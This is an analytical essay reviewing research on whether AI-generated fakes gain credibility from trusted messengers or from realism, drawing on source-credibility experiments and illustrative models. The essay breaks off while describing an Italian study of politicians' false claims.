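# Trusted messengers and AI-generated falsehoods: does credibility come from who shares a fake or from how real it looks?

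## What is claimed, and the research on trust behind it

Many researchers who study political deception suspect that AI-generated falsehoods do most of their harm when a politician, broadcaster or other trusted figure passes them on, and that how real they look matters much less.

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a video of workers at a city's water plant tipping a dark liquid into the supply. An anonymous account with 300 followers posts it, and a few dozen people watch it in a week. Then the host of a popular regional radio programme shares the same file with 400,000 listeners and adds that the mayor owes them an explanation. By evening the shops have run out of bottled water. The host showed the video to far more people and also lent it his reputation, so we can't attribute the panic to his reputation alone. Someone who blames the video's realism can fairly answer that the listeners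 would have panicked whoever had shown it to them, as long as enough of them saw it.

*Synthetic media* are images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI. A *deepfake* is synthetic audio, images or video showing a real person doing or saying something they did not. *Not Just Fake News* (2026), a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, describes legal definitions that range from the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers only intimate depictions of identifiable people, to Chinese rules that cover nearly all AI-generated content. The water-plant video is synthetic media, but it is a deepfake only if the workers in it have real employees' faces. *Realism* is how hard it is to tell a synthetic item from an authentic one by looking or listening.

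A *carrier* is anyone who passes a fake on to a new audience. A *trusted intermediary* is a person, outlet or institution that passes a claim on to an audience that already trusts it. The radio host is a trusted intermediary for his fans but only a carrier for listeners who distrust him. *Source credibility* is how expert and how honest an audience thinks a source is. *Reach* is the number of people who see the falsehood. *Vouching* is the extra belief the falsehood gains because a trusted intermediary passed it on, apart from the effect of extra reach. If the same 400,000 people had seen the video in a paid advertisement from an unknown company and panicked just as much, the host would have supplied reach but no vouching. An *elite cue* is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure that people use as a shortcut to an opinion.

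The suspicion that a falsehood's credibility depends on who shares it is much older than AI. It draws on work in psychology, sociology and political science, most of it done when the falsehoods being studied were printed or broadcast.

### One article, two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, asked whether people change their minds more when they believe a trustworthy source wrote what they are reading. Their subjects were Yale undergraduates on a history course. Five days before the experiment, the students filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, giving their views on four current controversies and rating a long list of sources. The senior experimenter then came as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets containing one short article on each controversy, with the name of an author or periodical at the end.

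The experiment varied the name on each article. Each article had a version for and a version against, and some students read each version under a credible name while others read it under a name few of them trusted. For instance, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7 percent of the students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3 percent rated trustworthy.

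Hovland and Weiss counted how many opinions moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted those that moved away. The net change was 23.0 percent of cases when the article carried a credible name and 6.6 percent when it carried a less credible one. On a four-question quiz about the facts in each article, the two groups scored almost the same, 3.36 and 3.26, so the name changed what students accepted but barely affected what they learned. The effect varied by topic. Oppenheimer's name produced a net change of 36 percent and *Pravda*'s produced none, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist's name produced slightly more change than *Fortune* magazine's, 16.7 percent against 12.9.

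Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again, without warning. Agreement with the credible sources had dropped by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, which closed the gap and left net changes of about 12 and 14 percent. Earlier research on army films had found delayed persuasion of this kind, known as the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss proposed that readers at first resist an article from a distrusted source, and that this resistance fades faster than their memory of the content. This can happen even if readers remember who wrote the piece, as long as the name no longer comes to mind along with the argument.

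The immediate result fits the view that credibility comes from who shares a fake, and AI fakes can do a good deal of harm quickly, for example by causing a run on bottled water or spreading a rumour on the eve of a vote. But over a month the trusted messenger's advantage may vanish, and a fake from an account that nobody trusts could gain believers as people forget where it came from. The sample was also small, with only 61 students attending all three sessions.

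Hovland and Weiss's experiment had no neutral source, and they attributed the difference mainly to rejection of the untrustworthy names. The 16-point gap may therefore reflect distrust of sources like *Pravda* more than trust in sources like Oppenheimer, which would make it weaker evidence for the idea of vouching. Most fakes first appear under names the audience has never heard of, and the experiment does not show how an unknown name would have fared. Each source was also presented as the author, not as someone passing on another person's work. A politician who reposts a stranger's video with the comment "worth watching" takes on less responsibility for it, and it is an open question whether followers give it less weight as a result.

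The students were also a captive audience, as Hovland and Weiss acknowledged. Everyone read every article, so differences in reach could not affect the result. That made the measurement clean, but outside the lecture hall people choose what they look at, and the messenger strongly influences that choice.

### Opinion leaders in Decatur

A separate line of research at Columbia University examined how messages reach people. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues set out to document the media's direct effects on voters. They found instead, according to AURA Lab's *Two Step Flow*, that personal contacts swayed voters more than radio or print did. People the researchers called opinion leaders followed the media and passed on what they took from it to everyone else.

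To test the idea, the Columbia team interviewed 718 women in Decatur, Illinois, about how they made everyday decisions on shopping, fashion, public affairs and which films to see. Katz and Lazarsfeld (1955) reported the results in *Personal Influence*. They described a "two-step flow" from the media to opinion leaders, who interpret what they take in and pass it on to less active people in their own personal networks. Katz (1957) reviewed the successive studies in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* and judged that they largely supported the hypothesis while refining it considerably. Later critics have objected that influence rarely stops at two steps, because opinion leaders also influence one another.

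This work is the source of the idea that a falsehood needs someone to pass it on to its final audience. But an opinion leader is an informal, local figure whom the people she influences know personally, unlike the politician or broadcaster in the claim. If she counts as a trusted intermediary, so does a cousin who forwards the water-plant video to a family chat group, and probably almost everyone who shares anything with friends. Counting all these people makes the claim more plausible but much less informative. Nearly every fake that spreads will have passed through someone whom somebody trusts, so it is hard to say what evidence could count against the claim.

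The Decatur interviews can show whom people remember as having influenced them. They are weaker evidence that the influence was real, because friends tend to share tastes and opinions before any particular conversation. An opinion leader who relays a story and explains what to make of it also both widens its reach and vouches for it, and an interview can hardly separate how much each contributed.

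### Taking positions from leaders

The political version of the idea owes most to the American political scientist John Zaller. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller, 1992) synthesizes earlier studies into a general theory of how people turn information from elites and the media into political preferences. Zaller applies the theory, whose core is the Receive-Accept-Sample model, to topics that include foreign policy, racial equality and presidential approval.

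In this model, people who pay more attention to politics are more likely to meet a political message and understand it. People resist messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they average the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind fastest. Elite cues matter when people decide whether to accept a message, because a party label tells supporters whether the message comes from their own side.

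The chance that a message changes someone's answer is the chance of receiving it times the chance of accepting it once received. Suppose, with invented figures, that a message runs against the leanings of three people. A political obsessive might receive nine such messages in ten and accept one in ten of those, a 9 percent chance of change. Someone who half-follows the news might receive half and accept half of those, which makes 25 percent. A person who ignores politics might receive one in ten and accept eight in ten of those, or 8 percent. The half-attentive are therefore the easiest to move. A famous politician who shares a fake can raise both chances among supporters, because more of them see it and they see that it comes from someone on their side. Opponents become more wary when they see who shared it, so the politician's endorsement may well reduce their belief.

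*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) restates the central argument of Zaller's 1992 book, that many citizens, faced with a confusing number of issues, adopt the positions of the political figures they most trust. Among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey, 89 percent of those who wanted to stay in Iraq did not back government action on global warming, compared with 37 percent of those who wanted to pull out. The two issues have no obvious logical connection. Zaller suspects that people learn from their party's leaders which opinions go together, though he grants that survey data of this kind fit other explanations too.

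Zaller also thinks the book overstated its case, citing the political scientist Gabriel Lenz. Lenz found that presidents and candidates can change their supporters' minds on major issues, but that those supporters then give the adopted opinions little weight when they vote. "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it," as Zaller puts it. Leaders also often pick positions that they expect the public to like. If politicians choose which fakes to share in the same way, some of the belief that seems to come from them existed before they shared the fake.

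This work concerns opinions about policy. Someone short of time can sensibly rely on a trusted leader's view of whether to raise taxes on the rich. But whether workers poisoned a reservoir is a question of fact, and a video of them doing it looks like evidence. Zaller's theory does not imply that people defer to leaders as readily on questions of fact as on questions of policy, and more recent experiments on elite cues have had to test this separately.

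### Where researchers divide

Simon and Altay (2025) make the fullest recent case that people matter more than technology. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, they argue that politicians' own willingness to misinform, lie and break other norms mattered far more than AI in the national elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. They limit their argument to broadly democratic countries.

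They argue partly that mass persuasion is difficult by any means, citing an analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They also argue that a falsehood has no effect until somebody sees it, and most people get their politics from a small number of sources they already trust. AI makes a fake cheaper to produce but no easier to notice among everything else on a screen. People who seek out false stories had plenty to choose from before AI.

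*Don't Panic (Yet)* argues that misinformation producers have seldom needed realism, which it calls quality. Photoshop has been around for decades, but they still use old photographs with false captions, because these are good enough for an audience that wants the story to be true. Simon and Altay add that a poor video from an old smartphone, shared by the BBC, will have much more impact than a high-quality video shared by the median social media user, because people trust the BBC to authenticate what it shows. AI can make a video look better, but it can hardly improve the standing of the person who posts it.

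The comparison is an illustration, which Simon and Altay support with a 2021 article by Harris on how video gets its force as evidence from its source. The comparison also doesn't separate the BBC's good reputation from its vast audience, and either would give its video more impact. Simon and Altay think elite cues have limited power over what people believe, and that people stop following their party when it strays too far from their own interests. They concede that the evidence is thin, and that it rules out strong effects of AI on elections but not subtle ones. But they reject the idea that a more convincing fake is much more dangerous for that reason alone.

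Others expect realistic fakes that cost little to make to deceive at scale, whoever shares them. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* quotes the phrase to dispute it. In Farid and McIsaac's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (2024), the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that AI-generated misinformation would definitely affect the election, though he did not know by how much.

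The psychological reason for this fear is the *realism heuristic*, a mental shortcut by which people believe what they see. People scrolling through a feed rarely weigh each item carefully, and a lifelike video seems to let them witness the event themselves. If that is how they judge, they have little reason to ask who posted it. The economic reason is that a newsroom must use AI carefully to protect its reputation, whereas a fabricator with nothing to lose can produce convincing material quickly and cheaply. Simon and Altay assume that falling costs do help producers of misinformation more than they help reliable publishers. They doubt only that the extra material will find an audience.

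Not everyone who worries about deepfakes relies on the realism heuristic. In a commentary, AlgoSoc calls the argument from it theoretically convincing, but notes that in recent studies deepfakes were not necessarily better at misleading people than written falsehoods or pictures taken out of context. AlgoSoc sees a greater danger that people who know anyone can forge a video may come to doubt authentic ones.

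Researchers also disagree about how much the 2024 elections can show. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that the catastrophe some people feared did not happen that year, but warn that this success "should not be mistaken for stability". They treat the quiet year as evidence only about that year's tools and habits. Simon and Altay's case rests mostly on scarce attention and on how people choose whom to trust, and they expect those defences to hold even when anyone can make lifelike fakes in bulk. Whether they are right depends on whether the defences are independent of realism, and in one kind of case they do not seem to be. Before the 2024 presidential primary in New Hampshire, up to 20,000 voters received automated calls in which an AI-generated voice mimicking President Biden discouraged them from voting. The callers had copied a trusted person instead of relying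 on one to pass the message on, and a more realistic copy would have made the source seem more credible. The remark that AI can hardly raise the standing of a source fits an unknown account posting a video better than it fits a cloned voice on the telephone.

Anstead and Cammaerts (2025), in *Seeing is believing*, collected 402 pieces of visual misinformation during elections in Belgium, France, Britain and the United States, using dummy accounts that followed prominent left-wing or right-wing users. The collection shows what such feeds contained but is weak evidence of what the average voter saw. Much of the material was not especially credible, and a good deal of it was satire. Anstead and Cammaerts doubt, for example, that anybody mistook an AI-generated image of Keir Starmer, the British Labour leader, in a rainbow hijab for a photograph. They think that pictures like this give a political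 belief a visible form, which supporters can rally round and use to recognise one another. A picture can have this effect without deceiving anyone, whoever shares it. They dispute the common assumption that the danger simply grows as fakes become more believable.

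## Putting the claim in a form that can be tested

The claim that trusted intermediaries are the main pathway for harm from AI fakes could mean that most people who believe a fake got it from a trusted intermediary, or that stopping intermediaries from passing fakes on would prevent more harm than any other measure. Someone deciding where to spend effort needs to know whether the second is true, but most of the evidence researchers can collect, such as records of who saw a post and from whom, is about the first.

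A claim can be true in one sense and false in the other. Suppose that 100,000 people believe the water-plant video and that 80,000 of them first heard of it from the radio host. The headcount claim is true. But if the host had not mentioned it, a social media platform might have recommended it to 70,000 of those 80,000 people that evening, and they might have believed it anyway. In that case, the host's silence would have prevented only 10,000 of the 100,000 false beliefs.

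Suppose instead that the host persuades only 20,000 listeners, but their excited posts prompt the platform to show the video to millions of strangers, 180,000 of whom believe it. The host directly persuaded only a tenth of the believers. Yet without the broadcast, only the few dozen followers of the anonymous account would have seen the video, so stopping the broadcast would have prevented almost all the harm.

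Epidemiologists face the same ambiguity with the *attributable fraction*. To calculate it, they subtract the risk of a disease among people without some exposure, such as obesity, from the whole population's risk, then divide by the whole population's risk. Researchers read the result both as the share of disease that the exposure explains and as the share that removing the exposure would prevent. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that these are not equivalent. The share prevented depends on the intervention. Better diets and liposuction both reduce obesity, but nobody should expect them to save the same number of lives. Similarly, a newsroom that checks pictures more carefully and a platform that hides a politician's posts both reduce the sharing of fakes, but the politician's supporters may go looking for the hidden posts.

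Levine also warns that the fraction grows as researchers define the exposure more broadly. For example, a researcher who treated being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could report a fraction of 100 percent and learn nothing about the cause. Similarly, the headcount claim becomes easier to satisfy if every relative with a family chat group counts as a trusted intermediary.

### A simple model

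The number of people who believe a fake is the number it reaches multiplied by the share of them who believe it. A trusted intermediary widens the fake's reach and, by vouching for it, raises the share who believe it. Realism also raises that share, and it may widen reach by making intermediaries more likely to pass the fake on.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, made a similar calculation for 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines. They used experiments to estimate how much each link would discourage a reader from getting vaccinated and, according to the University of Pennsylvania, combined the estimates with Facebook's figures for how many users had viewed each one. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but far fewer people saw them. According to CIDRAP's news report on the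 study, flagged posts lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, and unflagged sceptical posts lowered it by 2.28. More than 50 million users viewed one *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. The article was not a fake, and these figures don't measure how much of its effect came from the newspaper's reputation. They show that large differences in reach can outweigh differences in how persuasive each item is.

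### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A fake reaches 100,000 people if no trusted intermediary shares it and 2 million if one does. It comes in a crude version and a realistic one.

| | Crude fake | Realistic fake |
|---|---|---|
| Share who believe it without an intermediary | 10% | 15% |
| Share who believe it when an intermediary vouches for it | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that an intermediary takes it up | 10% | 40% |
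| Expected believers | 49,000 | 249,000 |

The expected number of believers is an average over many such fakes. An intermediary shares the realistic fake four times in ten, and 30 percent of 2 million people, or 600,000, then believe it. The other six times, 15 percent of 100,000 people, or 15,000, believe it. The average is 0.4 × 600,000 + 0.6 × 15,000, or 249,000. For the crude fake, the average is 0.1 × 400,000 + 0.9 × 10,000, or 49,000. About 96 percent of the believers in the realistic fake come through an intermediary, so the headcount claim holds easily here.

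When an intermediary shares the realistic fake, 40 times as many people believe it. The larger audience accounts for a factor of 20, and the intermediary's vouching for only a factor of 2. An advertiser with no reputation who bought the same audience of 2 million would still get 300,000 believers.

The realistic fake's expected number of believers is five times the crude one's, mostly because intermediaries share it four times as often. Realism seems to matter much less when sharing is held fixed, because the realistic version gets only 1.5 times as many believers as the crude one, with or without an intermediary. If intermediaries shared both fakes equally often, the realistic one would average 73,500 believers, only 24,500 more than the crude one. If they shared it four times as often but audiences found it no more believable, it would average 166,000, a gain of 117,000. The remaining 58,500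 of the 200,000 gap appears only when both effects are present.

In this example, realism matters mainly because it convinces intermediaries. Simon and Altay may well be right that audiences rarely demand realism, but a picture editor with a reputation to protect may be harder to convince, and a fake that convinces the editor also reaches the editor's audience.

Most people who believed the realistic fake did so because an intermediary shared it and because it looked real, so the two explanations are not simple rivals. Blocking take-up altogether would cut the number of believers from 249,000 to 15,000, a fall of 94 percent, and making every copy crude would cut it to 49,000, a fall of 80 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because most believers depended on both factors. Levine describes the same pattern in medicine, where researchers can often attribute one heart attack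 equally to high blood pressure and to high cholesterol. In *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004) found a related problem: splitting a cause's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't is reliable only where the cause and the step do not interact, and here they plainly do.

Partial measures are more feasible than total ones. Halving intermediaries' take-up of the realistic fake, from 40 percent to 20, leaves 132,000 expected believers. A measure that acts on generation and makes half of the realistic fakes crude leaves 149,000. Acting on intermediaries does slightly better, but the gap is too small to show which approach is preferable, because halving one quantity may be much harder than halving the other.

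A small change in the assumptions can also change which measure leaves fewer believers. If intermediaries never shared crude fakes, making half of the realistic fakes crude would leave 129,500 believers, slightly fewer than halving take-up would. If they shared both kinds equally often, at 10 percent, halving take-up would leave about 44,000 believers, compared with about 61,000 if half of the fakes were made crude. Much of the case for measures against realism therefore depends on how much more readily intermediaries share realistic fakes than crude ones.

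### Do realistic fakes win over intermediaries?

In March 2026 newsrooms discovered that they had published AI-generated pictures of the war in Iran. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, report that the images fooled international outlets, including the German broadcaster DW, where they work. After journalists grew suspicious of several pictures from the agency SalamPix, media companies searched its material and found many more. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* names *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* among the German outlets that ran such images. Experienced journalists probably would not have accepted obvious fakes. But the pictures also came through photo agencies, which newsrooms normally trust, so the agencies may have vouched for them to editors, as editors then did to readers. We can't tell from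 this episode whether the pictures' realism or their source mattered more.

Other intermediaries seem to need much less convincing. In the same month, several Taiwanese news outlets ran an AI-generated picture of Nicolás Maduro, the ousted Venezuelan leader, in a solitary cell. According to Annie Lab's *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated 'Maduro in detention' image as real* (2026), people had exposed the image as fake soon after it first circulated in January. A quick search would probably have stopped the outlets from running it, however lifelike it was. Summers's *Russian embassy's Putin selfie is an AI-generated fake* (September 2026) describes a Russian embassy sharing a picture of Vladimir Putin taking a selfie with other leaders at a summit that two of them had not attended. The embassy could easily have checked this, so it may not have cared.

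Some politicians commission the fakes themselves. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) mentions French parties that published AI-generated images of crowds of migrants before the 2024 parliamentary elections. A party that makes its own image needs no persuading to share it, so in the model its take-up is 100 percent whether the image is crude or realistic. The link between realism and take-up is therefore probably strong for intermediaries who want to be accurate and weak for those who are careless or willing to deceive. Averaging over all intermediaries would hide this difference.

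Belief and sharing can also diverge among ordinary carriers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated AI-generated fake news about 20 percent less accurate than fake news written by humans, yet shared both at similar rates, around 12 percent. If broadcasters and politicians behave the same way, a less believable fake will not necessarily be shared less. Few studies have looked at professionals, though. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) notes the shortage of research on training for journalists, analysts and content moderators, and adds that experience in forensics or facial recognition does not by itself make people reliably better at spotting AI-generated images. Editors may be more cautious than their readers but no better at telling real images from AI-generated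 ones.

### Evidence for and against each link

The model has several links, and each could fail on its own.

| Link | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries widen reach | Views jump after a trusted figure shares a fake, well beyond its earlier growth | Most views come before the trusted figure shares it, or comparable fakes spread as far without one |
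| Intermediaries add vouching | People randomly assigned to see a fake under a trusted name believe it more than people who see it under an unknown name | Belief is the same under both names, or only a distrusted name changes it |
| Realism adds belief | A lifelike version convinces more people than a crude version of the same claim from the same source | Both versions convince equally many |
| Realism wins over intermediaries | Editors or politicians' staff, offered both versions, pass on the lifelike one more often | They share crude fakes just as readily, or share fakes they know to be false |
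| Blocking intermediaries prevents belief | Fewer people believe a fake in places where trusted outlets declined to run it | The same people meet the fake by another route and believe it |

Hovland and Weiss's experiment provides no evidence for the row on vouching, because it had no unknown source. Traced cases can show that a broadcaster shared a story before its views jumped, but they are weaker evidence that the broadcaster caused the jump, because newsrooms and politicians tend to pick up stories that are already spreading. The prevention claim depends on the last row, which is the hardest to test because nobody can observe the same week both with and without the broadcast.

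Researchers can usually observe spread more easily than belief. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the six-level Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses to assess covert influence operations. The levels range from spreading within one community on one platform to triggering a policy response. A fake could rise several levels even if hardly anyone believed it.

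### Harm with few believers, or none

The number of people who believe a fake is only a rough measure of its harm. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) assessed 112 items, possibly made or altered with AI, that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated. They asked whether each item was substantively false, whether acting on it could do real damage, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people were able and motivated to act. They judged that 46 items could cause or contribute to specific harms. Of the other 66, they excluded 24 because too few people believed them. One of these was a video of a cruise ship dumping sewage at sea, which drew more than 1.8 million views but overwhelming scepticism. These proportions do not describe AI fakes in general, because Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking.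 The judgements also concern potential rather than demonstrated harm.

A falsehood can do harm even if very few people believe it. Cunliffe-Jones and O'Leary's team cite Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who changed his country's health policy after learning of a scientist's false theory that HIV does not cause AIDS. Few South Africans had heard of the theory. A fake can also draw political attention without reaching many people. A fake video of a Conservative MP defecting to the rival party Reform UK drew only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in parliament, though that doesn't show that anybody there believed it. A fuller model would weight each believer by the damage that person could do, and a fake sent privately to one minister might then count for more than one that convinced 100,000 people.

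Other harms don't depend on anyone believing the fake. Sexual deepfakes can humiliate the person they depict even if every viewer knows they are synthetic, and people can use them for blackmail. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026), which examines why deepfakes are wrong, suggests that a fake may not harm its subject if its maker discloses the manipulation. That seems more plausible for satire than for sexual images, because a label probably does little to lessen the humiliation. A rule for broadcasters would have little effect on an image that circulates among classmates, but a limit on the AI tool might stop one of them from making it.

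Fakes can also make people doubt authentic videos, which worries AlgoSoc. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), people in Sudan reject genuine material as deepfakes largely because they want to protect what they already believe. A politician caught on a real recording can exploit such doubts by calling the recording fake, an advantage known as the *liar's dividend*. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) argues that even a debunked deepfake can weaken the credibility of recordings as evidence. The model scores a debunked fake at zero if nobody believes it, however much doubt it leaves behind.

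## Measuring what the messenger adds to belief

To measure vouching, researchers have to change the messenger and keep everything else about a falsehood the same. Suppose they show the water-plant video to 1,000 people. Half, chosen at random, see the radio host's name above it, and the rest see the name of an account they have never heard of. Random assignment should give the two groups a similar mix of people. Everyone watches the same video, so reach can't explain a difference between the groups. If the first group rates the video a point more believable than the second, the host's name accounts for the difference.

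The size of the difference depends on what the second group sees. An unknown account gives the fairest test, because unknown accounts post most fakes first. Some experiments show no name at all, which removes a clue that people online nearly always have. Others use a messenger the audience distrusts, as Hovland and Weiss did with their students, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from trusting one name and how much from distrusting the other.

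### Real outlets and an invented one

Two experiments that Cambridge psychologists published together in 2024 show how much the comparison matters. The first ran on the website of *Bad News*, an online game that teaches players to spot misinformation. Before playing, 10,541 visitors rated the reliability of false headlines, laid out as tweets, from 1 to 7. Some saw the headlines with the source blurred out. Others saw them under the name of a real American outlet with either a liberal reputation, such as CNN or the *New York Times*, or a conservative one, such as Fox News or Breitbart. The average rating was 3.57 with a source and 3.35 without.

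In the second experiment, 790 Americans read a description of an invented news publisher before rating five false headlines. The researchers told half of them that the publisher followed journalistic principles of truthfulness and accuracy, and the other half that it was known for questionable stories with little basis in fact. A dial beside the text pointed to "Credible" or "Not Credible". The headlines' average rating was 3.94 with the credible publisher and 2.43 with the other.

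The second gap, 1.51 points, is about seven times the first, 0.22. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average, and call the result *d*. The standard deviation was about 1.4 points in the first experiment, which gives a *d* of 0.15, and about 1.0 in the second, which gives 1.55. The second effect is ten times the first in these units partly because its ratings varied less.

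Suppose we pick one person at random from each group. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.15 means that the person who saw a source gives the higher rating about 54 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. With a d of 1.55, the person who read about a credible publisher gives the higher rating about 86 times in 100. With more than 10,000 participants, an effect of 0.15 is statistically significant, but it is still small.

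Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers compared. The first experiment compared headlines from a mix of outlets, including some that many participants disliked, with headlines that had no source. Among participants who were not political moderates, headlines scored 3.65 under an outlet from their own side, 3.38 under one from the other side, and 3.40 with no source. The second experiment compared an excellent reputation with a terrible one, and it came close to telling participants the answer. Participants who had just read that a publisher's stories had little basis in fact were asked whether one of those stories was reliable, and they could say no without any special trust in anybody.

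The first experiment is much closer to a real feed, where people see a name and logo and rely on their own opinion of them. It may understate the effect, though, because people mostly follow outlets they like, so the rating of 3.65 is probably a better guide than the overall average. The website also couldn't assign visitors at random. Visitors picked a number from 1 to 3 instead, and the groups came out very uneven, with 6,184 people seeing liberal outlets, 2,608 seeing conservative ones and 1,749 seeing no source. People who pick 1 may differ slightly from people who pick 3, which matters when the effect is this small.

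The second experiment had no group without a source, so it can't show whether the good reputation raised belief or the bad one lowered it. If headlines without a source would have scored about 3.35, as they did in the first experiment, about three-fifths of the gap came from the bad reputation. The comparison is rough because the participants and most of the headlines were different, but it agrees with Hovland and Weiss's view that rejecting a distrusted source affects belief more than accepting a trusted one. Headlines from a credible publisher on the participants' own political side scored 0.75 points higher than those from a credible publisher on the other side, but sharing the participants' politics did not significantly help a disreputable publisher.

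The Cambridge team also tested whether a crowd's approval makes a falsehood more believable. Among 7,788 other visitors to the game's website, false headlines scored 2.68 with more than 1,000 likes and retweets, 2.76 with fewer than ten, and 3.07 with the counts cropped out. The difference between many likes and few was small enough to be chance. The researchers suspect that showing any counts made the headlines look more like social media posts, which people distrust. Telling people directly that others believed the headlines did raise scores. In a further experiment with 730 people, headlines averaged 2.83 when participants read that more than 72 percent of earlier participants had judged them reliable, and 2.34 when they read no such statement. A like may mean only that someone found a post funny, so it gives people little reason to think the post is true.

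### A BBC label on a false message

A forger can use a trusted name without its owner's help. In 2018 a fake BBC bulletin about a nuclear war between Russia and NATO spread so fast on WhatsApp that the BBC had to issue a clarification. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) tested what such a label adds to belief by showing 2,580 British WhatsApp users one message each, about climate change or new voter identification laws. The messages were either true or false, and either carried the BBC News logo and a link or named no source. One false message claimed that the sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, when the accurate figure was 0.1 to 0.2°C.

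Participants rated the message from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), with 2 meaning unsure. False messages averaged 1.89 with the BBC label and 1.65 without it, and true messages averaged 2.01 with it and 1.84 without it. The label raised ratings by 0.24 points for false messages and 0.17 for true ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Relative to the overall spread of ratings, the gain for false messages is an effect size (d) of about 0.2.

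Vaccari and colleagues stress that people responded to false messages with the label much as they did to true ones. This is partly because participants barely told true from false to begin with, and the average gap was only 0.16 points. Even with the label, the average rating for false messages stayed just below "not sure". The label seems to have made people less sceptical more often than it convinced them, although a minority may still have become certain.

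The label also made participants less likely to ask the sender for more information and more likely to stay silent. These effects may matter more than the small gain in belief, because WhatsApp encrypts messages, so only the people in a chat can challenge them. The label's effect on willingness to forward the message was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

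These results support the idea that a source's name affects belief, but not the claim that trusted intermediaries are the main pathway, because the BBC itself shared nothing. Even if a newsroom checked every picture perfectly, a stranger could still put its logo on a fake.

Two earlier WhatsApp experiments, summarized by Vaccari and colleagues, had mixed results. Munger and colleagues found that people in Colombia and Mexico were more likely to believe and share a false story when it came with a link to the outlet that had actually published it. Tsang showed people in Hong Kong a story about the role of Chinese police in suppressing protests. The source made no difference across the whole sample, but it did affect supporters of the extradition bill that had set off the protests when the story was attributed to an outlet that backed the opposition.

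### Who shared it and who published it

Vaccari and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a relative, a friend or an acquaintance had posted the message, but their article concentrates on the effect of the BBC label, not of the person passing it on. Sterrett, Malato and colleagues (2018), in *Who Shared It?*, measured the sharer's influence directly. Working with the survey organisation NORC, they asked 1,489 American adults how far they trusted eight public figures on health, among them Oprah Winfrey and the surgeon general. Participants later saw a mocked-up Facebook post in which a figure they had rated either trustworthy or untrustworthy shared an article about the risk of diabetes with the words "Check this out". The article carried the name of either the Associated Press or DailyNewsReview.com, which the researchers had invented.

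Participants rated the article on five qualities, which the researchers averaged into a trust score from 1 to 5.

| | Trusted sharer | Distrusted sharer |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | 3.48 | 3.15 |
| Invented website | 3.38 | 3.08 |

The sharer made a difference of about 0.3 points, compared with 0.1 or less for the publisher. An article from a made-up website, shared by someone the reader trusted, scored higher than an Associated Press article shared by someone the reader distrusted.

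The researchers compared a trusted sharer with a distrusted one, but a trusted publisher with an unknown one, so the results are weaker evidence for trusted messengers than they appear. If the researchers had replaced the invented website with a publisher that participants despised, the publisher's effect would probably have been larger. If they had included a sharer nobody knew, they might have found that part of the sharer's effect came from distrust. Only the publisher comparison fits the definition of vouching, and it showed an effect close to zero.

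Sterrett and colleagues also excluded 242 people who saw the Associated Press version but didn't know or trust the agency, and they had no matching group to exclude from the other version. The remaining Associated Press group was probably more trusting of news in general, so the publisher's real effect may be even smaller. When asked directly, participants said that seeing the agency's name had made them trust the article more, but their ratings were hardly affected. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people what they rely on.

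The article was true, and the five qualities included how entertaining it was. The experiment therefore shows that people judge an article partly by its sharer's reputation, but not how much that reputation would add to belief in a falsehood.

### Politicians' false claims

In *Politicians' misinformation, its correction, and partisanship in Italy*, Quaranta and Arrigoni (2025) tested false claims actually made by three Italian politicians on 1,984 people. The control group rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with a plain statement such as "In the EU, Italy is the country where people work the most", without being told that a politician had said anything. Another group read the politician's false claim before rating the same statement.

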